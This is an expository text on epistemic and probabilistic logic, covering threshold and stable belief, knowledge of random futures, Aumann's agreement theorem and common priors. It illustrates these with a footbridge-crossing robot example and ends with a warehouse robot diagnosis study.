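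A system that has to answer many questions about the same information can do most of the computation in advance. Liu and Belle (2026), in *Epistemic Modal Logic Meets Algebraic Model Counting*, convert an agent's knowledge base into a circuit. This can take exponential time, but the agent then needs only polynomial time to answer each question about what it knows. With some assumptions about the knowledge base, the method also works for probabilistic beliefs, including beliefs about beliefs. A robot could compile the rule about the deck and the wind before setting out, then use the circuit at every bridge it reaches.

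## From probabilities to "believes it holds" and "knows it may fail"

Credences come in degrees, but B_a(□safe) is either true or false. If robot a drops its assumption that the deck is firm, its credence in □safe is 0.99. Whether that amounts to belief depends on the rule for turning credences into beliefs.

### When a credence amounts to belief

The strictest rule equates belief with certainty, a credence of 1. In a finite model, an agent is certain of a proposition exactly when it is true at every world to which the agent gives positive probability. The worlds with positive probability form the agent's belief row, and all the axioms of KD45 hold. Under this rule, robot a believes □safe only if it also assumes that the deck is firm, which raises its credence to 1. If b then reports a loose deck, however, a cannot update by conditioning, because it would have to divide by the zero probability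 it gives to a loose deck.

People believe many things they are not certain of. The philosopher Richard Foley coined the term "Lockean thesis" for the idea that it is rational to believe a proposition when its probability is above some threshold. In *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change*, Flaminio, Godo and colleagues (2025) also allow belief when the probability equals the threshold. They require a threshold above 1/2, so that an agent never believes both a proposition and its negation.

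With a threshold of 0.99, robot a believes □safe without assuming anything about the deck. With a threshold of 0.9, it also believes that the deck is firm and that the wind is calm, since each has a probability of 0.9. But it does not believe the conjunction of the two, which has a probability of 0.81. Threshold belief is therefore not closed under conjunction, and no accessibility relation can define it.

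The gap widens over a long run. Suppose robot a has to take 100 steps, and each is safe with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The probability that all of them are safe is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

With a threshold of 0.99, agent a believes of each step that it will be safe but does not believe that the whole run will be, and a failure somewhere in the run is more likely than not. Even two steps are too many, since 0.99² = 0.9801, which is below the threshold. For agent a to believe that all 100 steps will be safe, each step would need a probability of about 0.9999 of being safe.

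Over a longer run, a's beliefs contradict one another. At 459 steps, the probability of at least one failure passes 0.99, so a believes that some step will fail but still believes of each step that it won't fail. Similarly, in David Makinson's preface paradox, an author believes every statement in a book but also believes that the book contains a mistake.

Flaminio and colleagues prove that, if every world has a positive probability, threshold beliefs are closed under deduction exactly when two conditions hold. One belief must imply all the others, and each world where this strongest belief is true must be more probable than all the worlds where it is false put together. With a threshold of 0.99, robot a's strongest belief is □safe. The least probable world where □safe is true has a probability of 0.09, against 0.01 for loose-strong, so a's beliefs are closed. The second condition is harder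 to meet when the strongest belief is true at many worlds. If it is true at n worlds, its probability must be above n/(n + 1), which is more than 0.999 for 1,000 worlds.

### Stable belief and its rivals

The philosopher Hannes Leitgeb proposed a rule that always gives closed beliefs. As *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (2025) explains, the rule requires the probability of an agent's strongest belief to stay above a threshold whatever the agent learns, provided the new information is compatible with the belief. The probability is lowest when the new information rules out every world where the belief is true except the least probable one, and rules out none of the worlds where it is false.

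In the worst case, the probability of □safe on the footbridge is 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.01) = 0.9. This is above the stability threshold of 0.85, so □safe passes the test, but nothing stronger does. "The deck is firm" fails because its probability could drop to 0.09 ÷ 0.19, or about 0.47. If b reported a loose deck, a's credence in □safe would fall from 0.99 to 0.9 and a would keep its belief. Stability doesn't ensure that a would keep the belief after learning both b's and c's readings, because together they are incompatible with □safe, and a stable belief can still be false.

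On the 100-step run, stability leaves a with almost no beliefs. "Step 17 will be safe" has a probability of 0.99, but a might learn that either step 17 will fail or all the other 99 steps will fail. It would then be almost certain that step 17 will fail. If we distinguish every possible sequence of safe and failed steps, a's only stable belief is that the 100 steps will not all fail. *Stability and Scepticism in the Modelling of Doxastic States* argues that Leitgeb's theory may be too sceptical for real life. Goodman and Salow (2023), in *Belief Revision from Probability*, consider someone who flips a coin until it lands heads. If beliefs about the number of flips have to be stable, one can either believe that there will be exactly one flip or believe nothing informative.

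Leitgeb's rule is less restrictive if we group the possibilities more coarsely. If agent a distinguishes only between step 17 being safe and being unsafe, its belief that the step is safe is stable. Goodman and Salow also make belief relative to a question, but they do not require stability. On their account, we include answers from most to least probable, keeping ties together, until their total probability reaches the threshold. The agent believes that one of the included answers is true.

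If the question is exactly which of the 100 steps will fail, and the threshold is 0.99, robot a believes that at most four will fail, which has a probability of about 0.997. If the question is whether step 17 will fail, a believes that it won't. For any one question, a's beliefs are closed under conjunction and jointly probable, but a cannot combine beliefs that answer different questions.

An agent's beliefs can depend heavily on the choice of question. If someone is about to flip a fair coin 100 times, all the exact sequences are equally likely, so an agent has no informative beliefs relative to the question of which sequence will occur, but it can believe that there will be no more than 90 heads relative to the question of how many there will be. In *Justification, Normalcy and Randomness*, Smith considers it a puzzle with no obvious solution what we may justifiably believe about striking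 outcomes of this kind.

In Hanti Lin and Kevin Kelly's theory, an agent rejects an answer if some other answer is more than a given number of times as probable. A run with no failures is 99 times as probable as a run that fails only at one given step. If the cutoff is 50 times, agent a rejects every run with a failure and believes that all 100 steps will be safe, although this has a probability of only 0.37. Goodman and Salow regard such improbable beliefs as the theory's major shortcoming.

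The table compares the rules. For the last three, we distinguish all four worlds on the footbridge and every sequence of outcomes on the longer run.

| Rule for belief | □safe on the footbridge | Each of the 100 steps is safe | All 100 steps are safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| certainty, without a's assumption | no | no | no |
| threshold of 0.99 | yes | yes | no |
| stability, threshold 0.85 | yes | no | no |
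| Goodman and Salow, threshold 0.99 | yes | no | no |
| Lin and Kelly, cutoff 50 | yes | yes | yes |

### Believing that the actual future is safe

"Each step is safe with probability 0.99" can describe two situations, and the calculation is the same in both. In one, each plank is either sound or rotten, and a sound plank cannot break. If all the planks are sound, every future is safe. In the other, every step has a 1% chance of a slip. "Every future is safe" is then false from the start, but a's belief that it will get through each step may still come true all 100 times.

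On the footbridge, a's credence in □safe is 0.99, but its credence that it will get across is 0.996, because it may get across even at loose-strong. With a threshold of 0.995, a would believe that it will get across without believing that every future is safe. The weaker belief has a 0.6 chance of coming true at loose-strong, where a belief in □safe would be false.

*Runtime Verification* draws a similar distinction between checking all of a system's possible executions and monitoring the current one. A monitor reports "true" or "false" once its observations settle whether a property holds on the current execution, and "?" until then. For the property "a does not fall on this crossing", a monitor that tracks only a's position reports "?" before the crossing and "true" once a is across. The "true" verdict raises the credence in □safe only from 0.99 to 0.99 ÷ 0.996, or about 0.994.

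### Three meanings of "may fail"

The other half of the formula, "the group knows it may fail", has at least three readings:

- On the ignorance reading, G cannot rule out that a failure will happen: ¬K_G ¬(F fail).
- On the possibility reading, G knows that some future contains a failure: K_G(◇fail).
- On the chance reading, G knows that a failure has at least a given chance, such as 0.4.

Let K_G mean distributed knowledge. At loose-strong, robot b alone satisfies only the ignorance reading, while b and c together satisfy all three:

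| Reading | b alone | b and c pooled |
|---|---|---|
| ignorance | true, because a may fall if the wind is strong | true, because a may fall |
| possibility | false, because every future is safe at loose-calm | true, because only loose-strong is left |
| chance of at least 0.4 | false, because the chance is 0 at loose-calm | true, because the chance is 0.4 at loose-strong |

The chance reading implies the possibility reading, since a failure with a positive chance occurs in some possible future. The reverse does not hold, because a group might know that a failure is possible without knowing whether its chance is 0.4 or one in a million.

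On the ignorance reading, the word "knows" adds nothing in S5. If G cannot rule out a failure, then by axiom 5 it knows that it cannot:

¬K_G ¬(F fail) → K_G ¬K_G ¬(F fail).

The converse follows from axiom T, so "A failure may happen, for all G knows" and "G knows that a failure may happen, for all G knows" are equivalent. The equivalence holds for distributed and common knowledge, but it can fail for E_G, whose accessibility relation need not be transitive. It can also fail for an individual whose knowledge does not satisfy axiom 5. In the version of the footbridge based on Stalnaker's system, robot a at loose-strong does not know that it will get across, but it believes that it knows. It therefore does not know that it cannot rule out a fall.

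The ignorance reading also removes the conflict between the two halves of the formula. At firm-calm, robot a correctly believes □safe, but its sensors do not rule out a fall, so the group consisting only of a satisfies the ignorance reading. Only the possibility and chance readings imply that a's belief is false.

Even so, the ignorance reading is close to one common account of the word "might" in the philosophy of language. On this account, "a might fall" is true if a fall is compatible with what some relevant group knows, and context determines which group. Suppose the world is loose-calm, and b sees the loose deck and says "a might fall". If only b's knowledge is relevant, the statement is true. If c's knowledge also counts, it is false, because b and c together can rule out a fall. Robot c could reply "No, it can't" even though b had described its own information correctly.

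The account also needs to define what the group knows. At loose-calm, b and c have distributed knowledge that a won't fall, but at least one of them doesn't know it individually. So "a might fall" is false for this pair if group knowledge means D_G, but true if it means E_G.

Another choice is whether to take into account conclusions that the group could draw but has not. Dorr, Goodman and Hawthorne, in *Knowing Against the Odds*, define "for all you know, φ" to mean that you are not in a position to know that φ is false. On this definition, failing to consider the question is not enough to make a fall possible for all you know. In the footbridge model, this definition agrees with one based only on what the robots already know, because they are logically omniscient.

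Dorr and colleagues also discuss the principle that if you know φ has a substantial objective chance, then for all you know, φ is true. This principle leads from the chance reading to the ignorance reading. At loose-strong, b and c know that a fall has a chance of 0.4, so they cannot rule it out.

### Knowing the future when it is random

The footbridge model uses a much stricter standard than this principle. The robots' information concerns only the present, so they can rule out a fall only if no possible future contains one. Nobody can know that a will get across if there is any chance of a fall, however small. If we applied this standard generally, we would know almost nothing about a random future.

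Dorr and colleagues show how difficult it is to relax the standard. A line of 1,000 fair coins lies on a table. Someone will flip them in order, stopping at the first heads or at the end of the line. You know all this, but not that coin 2 will land heads. Four claims then seem plausible:

1. You know that the flipper will not reach coin 1000.
2. For each coin after the first, if you know that the flipper will not reach it, you know that the coin before it will not land tails.
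3. For each coin, if you know that it will not land tails, you know that the flipper will not reach it.
4. You do not know that the flipper will not reach coin 1.

To reach coin 1000, the flipper would need 999 tails in a row, which has a probability of less than 1 in 10³⁰⁰. Claim 2 follows from the rules, because the flipper moves to the next coin after tails. Claim 3 reflects the Fair Coins principle that you can rule out tails on a coin you know to be fair only if you can rule out that someone will flip it. But the four claims are inconsistent. By claims 1 and 2, you know that coin 999 will not land tails, so by claim 3 you know that the flipper will not reach it. Repeating these steps for each earlier coin implies that you know the flipper will not flip coin 1, which contradicts claim 4.

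Dorr and colleagues argue that a sceptic who rejects claim 1 must also give up much everyday knowledge. For example, if a maple tree loses all its leaves every winter, it seems we can know that a particular leaf will be gone by February. But if a leaf still on the tree will probably stay there in any given hour, then each hour is like the flip of a coin biased towards tails, and by the same argument we cannot know that the leaf will fall by February. If we cannot know this now, we presumably cannot know in February that it has fallen, unless we have looked at the tree or heard about it.

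Saying that we have justified beliefs about the future instead of knowledge does not help much, because replacing "know" with "have justification to believe" produces the same puzzle.

Scepticism can also extend to the chances themselves, and on the chance reading a group must know those chances. One general principle that would support Fair Coins is that if, for all you know, φ has or will have a substantial chance, then for all you know, φ is true. Suppose you repeatedly flip a double-headed coin and eventually learn that it is not fair. Just before the decisive flip, the coin is fair for all you know. By the principle, it is also possible, for all you know, that the coin is fair and will land heads next. Yet when it lands heads, you can infer that it is not fair. Dorr and colleagues find this odd, but acknowledge that many sceptics about the future already have reason to accept such inferences.

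### Replies to the coin puzzle

Dorr and colleagues reject claim 3 and Fair Coins. They keep a weaker principle: if a coin is fair and someone will in fact flip it, then for all you know it will land tails. This principle allows you to know that a coin will not land tails even though, for all you know, the flipper will reach it, provided that the flipper will not in fact reach it.

This reply conflicts with axiom 4, the principle that if you know something, you know that you know it. Suppose you know that a coin will not land tails. By axiom 4, you know that you know this. If you also know the weaker principle, you can infer that the flipper will not reach the coin, which brings back claim 3. Dorr and colleagues therefore give up axiom 4, so the knowledge they describe cannot satisfy S5.

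In *At the threshold of knowledge*, Rothschild and Spectre question how much the case against scepticism shows, because it is unclear how many everyday predictions depend on processes like a series of coin flips. Radioactive decay resembles coin flips more closely than a falling leaf does. But they argue that anyone who thinks knowledge requires a high enough probability should reject Fair Coins anyway.

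Suppose the threshold is 0.99. You can know that the flipper will not reach coin 8, because the probability of that is 1 − 1/2⁷, or about 0.992. The probability that the flipper will not reach coin 7 is only 1 − 1/2⁶, or about 0.984, so you cannot know that. But you can know that coin 7 will not land tails, because this is equivalent to the flipper not reaching coin 8. Fair Coins seems right because, for a coin that someone is certain to flip, "not tails" means "heads". Here it means "the flipper does not reach coin 7, or coin 7 lands heads", and almost all of the 0.992 comes from the first alternative.

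The drawback of this view is that knowledge, like threshold belief, need not be closed under conjunction. "Coin 7 will not land heads" also has a probability of about 0.992. If you knew both that coin 7 will not land heads and that it will not land tails, you could infer that the flipper will not reach it, but the probability of that conclusion is below the threshold.

Goodman and Salow (2021), in *Knowledge from Probability*, keep closure by making knowledge relative to a question. Suppose the line of coins has no end and the question is which flip will be the first to land heads. With a threshold of 0.99, you believe it will be one of the first seven. If coin 1 then lands tails, you believe the first heads will be on one of coins 2 to 8. You have given up your belief that it would come by coin 7, although your earlier beliefs allowed for tails on coin 1.

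The paper gives two definitions of knowledge, both of which rank outcomes by how normal they are. Here an earlier first heads is more probable and therefore more normal. Suppose coin 7 will be the first to land heads:

- On a definition in the style of Stalnaker, you cannot rule out any outcome that you consider possible or that is at least as normal as the actual one. You then know in advance that the first heads will come by coin 7. Axiom 4 holds, but you know that coin 7 will not land tails even though the flipper will reach it, which violates the weaker principle.
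- On a definition in the style of Williamson, you also cannot rule out outcomes that are only slightly less normal than the actual one. These include a first heads on any coin up to coin 13, so for all you know, coin 7 will land tails. The weaker principle holds, but axiom 4 fails.

Long runs remain difficult for any account that allows such knowledge. Suppose a group knew that each of the 100 steps would be safe. If knowledge is closed under conjunction, the group would also know that the whole run would be safe. But it could calculate that the chance of a failure was about 0.63, so it would know both that a failure had a substantial chance and that none would happen. Rothschild and Spectre avoid this result by using a threshold and giving up closure. Goodman and Salow avoid it because the group's knowledge about each step answers a different question.

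K_G(◇fail) still holds on the footbridge. Robots b and c can know ◇fail without predicting what will happen, because it depends only on the present state of the deck and the wind. However, if we can know that some improbable events will not happen, the possibility reading no longer implies the ignorance reading. If the chance of a fall at loose-strong were one in a million instead of 0.4, robots b and c could know that some possible future contains a fall and also know that a will get across.

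## Why a confident agent and its group come to differ

The formula B_a(□safe) ∧ D_G(◇fail) describes how agent a and its group differ but not why. The difference has four possible causes. In the table, robot e is another robot without readings.

| Cause | Example on the footbridge | If both sides had the same readings |
|---|---|---|
| less information | a has no readings and a credence of 0.004 in a fall, while the pooled credence is 0.4 | their credences would be equal |
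| a wrong model or faulty sensor | a's camera is stuck on "firm", so a's credence in a fall is 0 | their credences would differ for as long as a trusted its camera |
| different priors | a and c both sense strong wind, but a thinks that 1 deck in 1,000 is loose and c thinks that 1 in 10 is, so their credences in a fall are 0.0004 and 0.04 | their credences would differ unless the readings settled the matter |
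| different thresholds for belief | a and e both have a credence of 0.99 in □safe, but a's threshold is 0.98 and e's is 0.995 | their credences would be equal, but only a would believe □safe |

Different thresholds alone cannot make the formula true. If the group knows ◇fail, its credence in □safe is 0, and nobody with that credence would believe □safe at any threshold. Thresholds matter on the ignorance reading of "may fail", which requires only that the group cannot rule out a failure.

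Missing information alone can make the formula true, but only if belief requires less than certainty. Suppose everything a has learned is true and the prior gives the actual world a positive probability. Then a has not ruled out the actual world, so if ◇fail is true there, a's credence in ◇fail is above 0 and a cannot be certain of □safe. Certainty would have to come from a false assumption, a faulty reading or a prior that excludes the actual world. The original robot a, which assumes with certainty that the deck is firm, therefore has a wrong model. Without that assumption and with a belief threshold of 0.99, it only lacks information.

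### What an agent with less information should expect

Suppose that a and the group have the same prior, and that the pooled information includes everything a has learned. The pooled information then divides the worlds that a cannot rule out into smaller cells. Let w_j be a's probability for cell j, and x_j the pooled credence in a fall in that cell. By the law of total probability, a's own credence in a fall is

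p = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ.

The right-hand side is also a's expectation of the pooled credence, meaning the average of the pooled credence's possible values, weighted by a's probabilities. On the footbridge, only loose-strong contributes, so the expectation is 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.004, the same as a's credence. If a expected the group to find the crossing more dangerous on average than a does, a should already have a higher credence.

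The equation can fail if the other side lacks some of the agent's information. At loose-strong, robot b's credence in a fall is 0.04. Robot b gives strong wind a probability of 0.1, and c's credence is 0.04 if the wind is strong and 0 otherwise. So b's expectation of c's credence is only 0.004, because c has not seen the loose deck.

The equation also limits how often a large gap can occur. The cells where the pooled credence is at least q contribute at least q times their total probability to p, and the other cells contribute at least 0. Hence

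Pr_a(pooled credence ≥ q) ≤ p/q.

This is Markov's inequality. For a gap as large as the one at loose-strong, the bound is 0.004/0.4 = 0.01, which equals the probability of a loose deck with strong wind. The bound is exact because the pooled credence is always either 0 or 0.4. If it could also take positive values below 0.4, these would account for part of p, and a pooled credence of 0.4 would be rarer.

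We can apply the same inequality to ◇fail. When the group knows ◇fail, its credence in ◇fail is 1, so a's probability that the group knows ◇fail is at most a's credence in ◇fail. An agent that believes □safe with a threshold of 0.99 therefore assigns a probability of at most 0.01 to the group knowing ◇fail. If the agent is also well calibrated, meaning that events happen about as often as it predicts, the group should know ◇fail in at most about 1% of the cases where the agent holds this belief.

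A similar limit applies when neither side has all of the other's information. *Contradictory Predictions* (2019) and *Bounds on the Probability of Radically Different Opinions* (2019) study how often two experts with the same prior can give very different probabilities for the same event. In a simple version of the argument, one expert is at least 95% confident that the event will happen, and the other is at least 95% confident that it won't. One of them must be wrong. A well-calibrated expert is both this confident and wrong at most 5% of the time, so the two can contradict each other this way at most 10% of the time.

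### Telling ignorance from error

Now suppose that a has a camera stuck on "firm" and trusts it completely. This makes a's credence in a fall 0, so the bound p/q is 0 for every positive q, and a is certain that the pooled credence is 0 too. But the pooled credence is still 0.4 on 1% of crossings. The gap is no more common than when a had no readings, but a can no longer foresee it. If b's and c's sensors work, a single gap shows that a's model is wrong.

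If a's credence is 0.004, by contrast, one gap proves little. If a's model is right and we compare a's credence with the pooled credence on ten different bridges, the probability of at least one gap as large as the one at loose-strong is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.1. The probability of three or more is about 0.0001, so three gaps would be strong evidence of a faulty model or a different prior.

This calculation assumes that the cases are independent. If agent a crossed the same bridge on ten days and only the wind changed, the probability of three or more gaps would be about 0.007, because a single loose deck could cause all of them.

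We also can't tell which side is wrong from frequent gaps alone. If b's camera were stuck on "loose", the pooled credence would be 0.4 whenever the wind was strong, so there would be ten times as many gaps even if a's model were right. We can find out which side is wrong from the outcomes. If the pooled credence of 0.4 is accurate, about 40% of those crossings should end in a fall, but if b's camera were stuck, only about 4% would.

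Robot a can allow for a faulty camera in its model. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.02 to the camera being stuck on "firm", whatever the state of the deck. When the camera shows a firm deck, a's probability that the deck is loose is then

(0.1 × 0.02) ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.02) ≈ 0.0022.

It therefore expects a gap of the same size about once in 4,500 such crossings. If b reports a loose deck, a can now update by conditioning and will conclude that its own camera is stuck.

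An agent that does not allow for other agents' errors can adopt them. *Deludedly Agreeing to Agree* (Hellman, 2013) describes two traders, Anne and Bob, and nine equally likely states, of which states 4 and 9 are good for a company's shares. Each trader buys if the probability of a good state is at least 0.3 and sells otherwise. The actual state is 2. Anne knows that it is one of states 1 to 4, so her probability is 1/4 and she sells. Bob should learn that it is one of states 1 to 3, but a faulty device reports states 4 to 6, so his probability is 1/3 and he buys. Anne does not know about the fault and infers from Bob's purchase that the state is not 1, 2 or 3. She concludes that it is 4 and starts buying too, so the traders now act alike, but both are wrong about the state.

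### Aumann's agreement theorem

Agent a cannot believe □safe and also believe that the group knows ◇fail. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) proves a related result for credences. If two agents have the same prior, and their credences in an event are common knowledge between them, then those credences are equal.

The proof is shortest if we treat the group as a single agent g that has all the pooled information, including a's:

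1. Suppose it is common knowledge that a's credence in a fall is p and g's is q.
2. Then a knows that g's credence is q, so g's credence is q at every world that a cannot rule out.
3. Because a's credence equals its expectation of g's credence, p is the average of g's credence over those worlds.
4. The average of a constant q is q, so p = q.

This proof uses only a's knowledge of g's credence. At loose-strong, a lacks this knowledge because the pooled credence is 0.4 at one of the four worlds a cannot rule out and 0 at the other three.

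Aumann's own proof also covers the case where each agent lacks some of the other's information. Let F be the event, μ the prior and P the set of worlds in the agents' common-knowledge row. P consists of whole cells of agent 1's knowledge, and agent 1's credence in F is q₁ in each of them, so μ(F ∩ C) = q₁μ(C) for each cell C. Adding these up gives μ(F ∩ P) = q₁μ(P). The same reasoning for agent 2 gives μ(F ∩ P) = q₂μ(P), so q₁ = q₂ if P has positive probability.

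In this general case, two agents can know each other's credences and still differ. Aumann's example has four equally likely worlds, and the event happens in worlds 1 and 4. Agent 1 can only distinguish worlds 1 and 2 from worlds 3 and 4, and agent 2 can only distinguish world 4 from the rest. In world 1, agent 1's credence is 1/2 and agent 2's is 1/3, and each knows the other's. But agent 2 cannot rule out world 3, where agent 1 would not know whether agent 2's credence was 1/3 or 1. The credences can differ because they are not common knowledge.

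If the credences are nearly common knowledge, they must be nearly equal. *Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures* (Pacuit and Yang, 2025) describes a version of this result that Dov Monderer and Dov Samet proved and Zvika Neeman refined. It replaces knowledge with a probability of at least r. Everyone assigns at least that probability to the credences being what they are, everyone assigns at least that probability to that fact, and so on. Agents with a common prior can then differ by at most 1 − r, so credences of 0.004 and 0.4 could meet this condition only if r were no higher than 0.604.

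Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian (2026), in *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems*, use two margins of error instead. Each agent must be able to tell, up to a margin δ, whether some event B has happened, and the credences must have the stated values on all but at most a fraction ε of B. The credences can then differ by at most an amount that depends on δ and ε. Their results also cover uncountable sets of worlds.

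Members can also agree with one another and still differ from the group. *The Quantum Agreement Theorem* (2025) notes that two agents can agree on a credence that differs from the one they would have after pooling their information. This happens on the altered bridge that can also fail at firm-calm, if all four worlds are equally likely. It is then common knowledge that b and c each have a credence of 1/2 in ◇fail, although together they know whether ◇fail is true.

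### When beliefs can be false

Aumann's proof assumes that agents never rule out the actual world. To see what can happen when they do, suppose a again assumes the deck is firm, while e assumes nothing. They have the same prior, but a's credence in a fall is 0 and e's is 0.004. Each agent's credence is the same at all four worlds, so both credences are common knowledge even though they differ. The proof fails here because a's knowledge cell contains all four worlds, but a calculates its credence from only the two where the deck is firm.

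In *How We Can Agree to Disagree*, Collins defines an agent's "doxastic blindspots" as the worlds that the agent would wrongly rule out if they were actual. The two worlds where the deck is loose are blindspots for agent a. Collins proves that the agreement theorem holds for common belief if the shared prior gives every agent's blindspots a probability of 0, but he argues that this condition makes the theorem vacuous. An agent may have to give its own blindspots a probability of 0, but it has no reason to do the same for another agent's. On the footbridge, agent e would have to give a loose deck a prior probability of 0 merely because agent a would fail to notice one.

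Agents can agree to disagree even when nobody is mistaken. At firm-calm, a and e have only true beliefs, but their credences differ because e cannot rule out that a is wrong about the deck. In *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, Lederman gives a two-world example with the same structure and considers it perhaps the most intuitive case of rational disagreement.

A false belief does not always lead agents to commonly believe that they disagree. At loose-strong, a and b disagree about the deck, but they do not commonly believe that they disagree, because a believes that b also takes the deck to be firm. Bonanno and Nehring's survey *Agreeing to Disagree* (1997) gives a condition under which such common belief is impossible. It must be possible to follow the agents' belief rows from the actual world to a world where they commonly believe that nobody has any false beliefs. Firm-calm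 is one such world for a and b, but there is none for a and e, because e's belief row always includes the loose worlds, where a is wrong.

The proof needs only the logic of belief, without any probabilities:

1. Suppose a and b commonly believe at the actual world that a believes φ and b does not.
2. Then a believes φ and b does not, both at u and at every world reachable from u.
3. At every world reachable from u, all beliefs are true, so φ is true.
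4. All the worlds in b's belief row at u are reachable from u, so b believes φ at u, which contradicts line 2.

Hellman uses a similar condition for probabilities. When it holds, the agents have a common prior if and only if there is no bet that they commonly believe to be profitable for every one of them. They may have updated from that prior on false information.

Agents who share a prior can also come to differ when they learn something to which the prior gave a probability of 0. *Conditional Probability Spaces and the Structure of Agreement* (Yang and Brandenburger, 2026) gives an example with four possible worlds. Alice and Bob share a prior that gives all its probability to one world, which is not the actual one. Bob learns that the actual world is one of the other three, and Alice learns that it is one of two of those three. The prior gave both pieces of information a probability of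 0, so it does not determine what they should believe next. Alice may become certain of one world and Bob of another, and they can be commonly certain that they disagree.

Yang and Brandenburger restore agreement without a prior over all the worlds. They require each agent to be certain of its own probabilities and to treat whatever it is certain of as part of its information. Agents with the same information must also have the same probabilities. In the footbridge example, "the deck is firm" would then be part of a's information, although it is false at the loose worlds.

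### Do agents start from the same prior?

The economist John Harsanyi argued that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. A common prior may be part of the design for robots that run the same software, but it is an assumption for people or for robots from different manufacturers.

Some economists have used the agreement theorem to argue against the assumption of common priors. As Lederman reports, Stephen Morris pointed out in 1995 that apparently rational people often disagree in public, which should be impossible if they have common priors. Aumann acknowledged in 1976 that such disagreements might count as evidence against Harsanyi's view, but he did not find them conclusive, because people who respect each other may still suspect each other of systematic errors in calculating probabilities.

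Lederman responds to Morris by identifying assumptions that Aumann's theorem leaves unstated. The agents must commonly know which prior they share, that they update by conditioning, that whenever they know something, they know that they know it, and that they update only on truths. Agents can in fact meet all these standards and still agree to disagree if they do not commonly know that they meet them.

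In one of his examples, there are six equally likely worlds. Arnheim can tell worlds 1 to 3 from worlds 4 to 6, and Diotima can tell worlds 1 and 2 from the other four. Diotima updates correctly at worlds 1 and 2, but at the others she would wrongly give a probability of 1/2 to world 6 and 1/6 to each of worlds 3, 4 and 5. At every world, Arnheim gives a probability of 1/3 to the proposition that the actual world is either 1 or 6, and Diotima gives it 1/2, so their disagreement is common knowledge. If world 1 is actual, both have updated correctly, but they can still disagree because Diotima would have made an error at worlds 3 to 6. In a group of robots, a software fault that appears only in other conditions could have the same effect.

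Hanson and Cowen (2007), in *Are Disagreements Honest?*, are less charitable to people who disagree. They argue that random influences on belief, together with each person's prior that he reasons better than others, seem to explain typical disagreements. Yet people seem to disapprove of such priors when they criticise others.

Another objection is that a common prior may have no clear meaning. In many models, the agents never had the same information. Faruk Gul, Eddie Dekel and Barton Lipman have questioned what it means to assign prior probabilities to worlds other than the actual one, since those worlds serve only to describe what the agents believe about each other. Bonanno and Nehring (1996), in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption under Incomplete Information*, reply that we can define a common prior in terms of the agents' present beliefs. For two agents, it means that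 they do not agree to disagree about any aspect of their beliefs, including expected values as well as probabilities.

An example from Gul shows why probabilities alone are not enough. Agent 1 knows whether it is raining and agent 2 does not. Whatever the weather, agent 1 considers it equally likely that agent 2's credence in rain is 0.4 or 0.5, and all this is common knowledge. The two agents cannot have a common prior. Agent 1's beliefs require the odds of rain to be the same whichever credence agent 2 has, but agent 2's odds are 2 to 3 in one case and even in the other. Aumann's theorem does not reveal this conflict, because there is no uncertain event for which both agents' credences are common knowledge. A bet does reveal it. Consider a ticket with these payoffs:

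| Agent 2's credence in rain | Payoff if it is raining | Payoff if it is dry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | $0 | $20 |
| 0.5 | $22 | $2 |

Agent 1 always expects the ticket to pay $11 and agent 2 always expects it to pay $12, so it is common knowledge that both would expect to gain if agent 1 sold it to agent 2 for $11.50. *Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs* (2020) credits Morris with a 1991 theorem that a common prior exists if and only if no such trade does.

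A common prior in this sense does not guarantee that anyone is right. At loose-strong, the beliefs of a and b are compatible with a common prior, but only one that gives loose-strong a probability of 0. Bonanno and Nehring's survey shows that if the prior must also give the actual world a positive probability, then whatever the agents commonly believe must be true, and they must commonly believe that nobody is mistaken about what they commonly believe. Robots a and b fail the second condition, because a wrongly believes that they commonly believe the deck is firm.

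Different priors matter less as shared evidence accumulates. *Change My View?* (2026) cites a 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins. If two agents with non-dogmatic priors observe the same complete and endless sequence of evidence, their probabilities for future events converge. For example, suppose a and c start with probabilities of 0.001 and 0.1 that the deck is loose. A noisy sensor is nine times as likely to report "loose" when the deck is loose as when it is firm. After five independent reports of "loose", a's probability is about 0.98 and c's is above 0.999. If a had started with a probability of 0, its probability would still be 0.

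## Two robot studies that learn the operators

On the footbridge, we could write down every accessibility relation because we knew what each robot's sensors measure. In larger systems, nobody may know exactly which situations an agent can tell apart. Sulc and Naddour (2025), in *Modal Logic Neural Networks*, propose learning this from data. They replace the accessibility relation with a matrix A, whose entry A[w, w′] is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much world w′ counts at world w. Truth values also lie between 0 and 1, and the operators become

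□φ(w) = the minimum over all w′ of 1 − A[w, w′] + φ(w′),

◇φ(w) = the maximum over all w′ of A[w, w′] + φ(w′) − 1.

□ can stand for K_a, B_a or "in every possible future", depending on what the matrix describes. If A[w, w′] is 1, the truth value of φ at w′ counts in full. If A[w, w′] is 0, w′ cannot lower the minimum below 1 or raise the maximum above 0, so it has no effect. When every entry is 0 or 1, the operators are those of a Kripke model.

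The designer supplies formulas that should be true at certain worlds, and the loss for each formula is 1 minus its truth value. Training adjusts the matrix in small steps to reduce the total loss. Suppose robot a reports at loose-strong that it knows the deck is firm, and the entry from loose-strong to itself starts at 0.9. "The deck is firm" has a truth value of 0 there, so K_a(firm) is at most 1 − 0.9 + 0 = 0.1, and the loss for the report is at least 0.9. Training therefore lowers the entry until loose-strong is barely accessible from itself. The learned relation is then not reflexive, so it describes belief rather than knowledge.

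### Learning what each camera sees

Sulc (2026) tried this in *Differentiable Modal Logic for Multi-Agent Diagnosis, Orchestration and Communication* on four simulated robots in a warehouse with eight shelves. Four of the shelves hold a box, which gives 70 possible worlds. Robot 1's camera covers shelves 1 to 4, robot 2's covers 3 to 5, robot 3's covers 5 to 8, and robot 4's covers only 2 and 7. The learning program receives the robots' reports in 28 of these worlds, but not the cameras' coverage. In the reports, each robot says of each shelf "I know it is occupied", "I know it is empty" or "I do not know".

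All the robots know that there are four boxes, so they can know more than they see. If robot 2 sees three empty shelves, the boxes must be on four of the other five. Robot 2 then knows that at least one of any two of those five shelves is occupied, but it doesn't know whether either particular shelf is.

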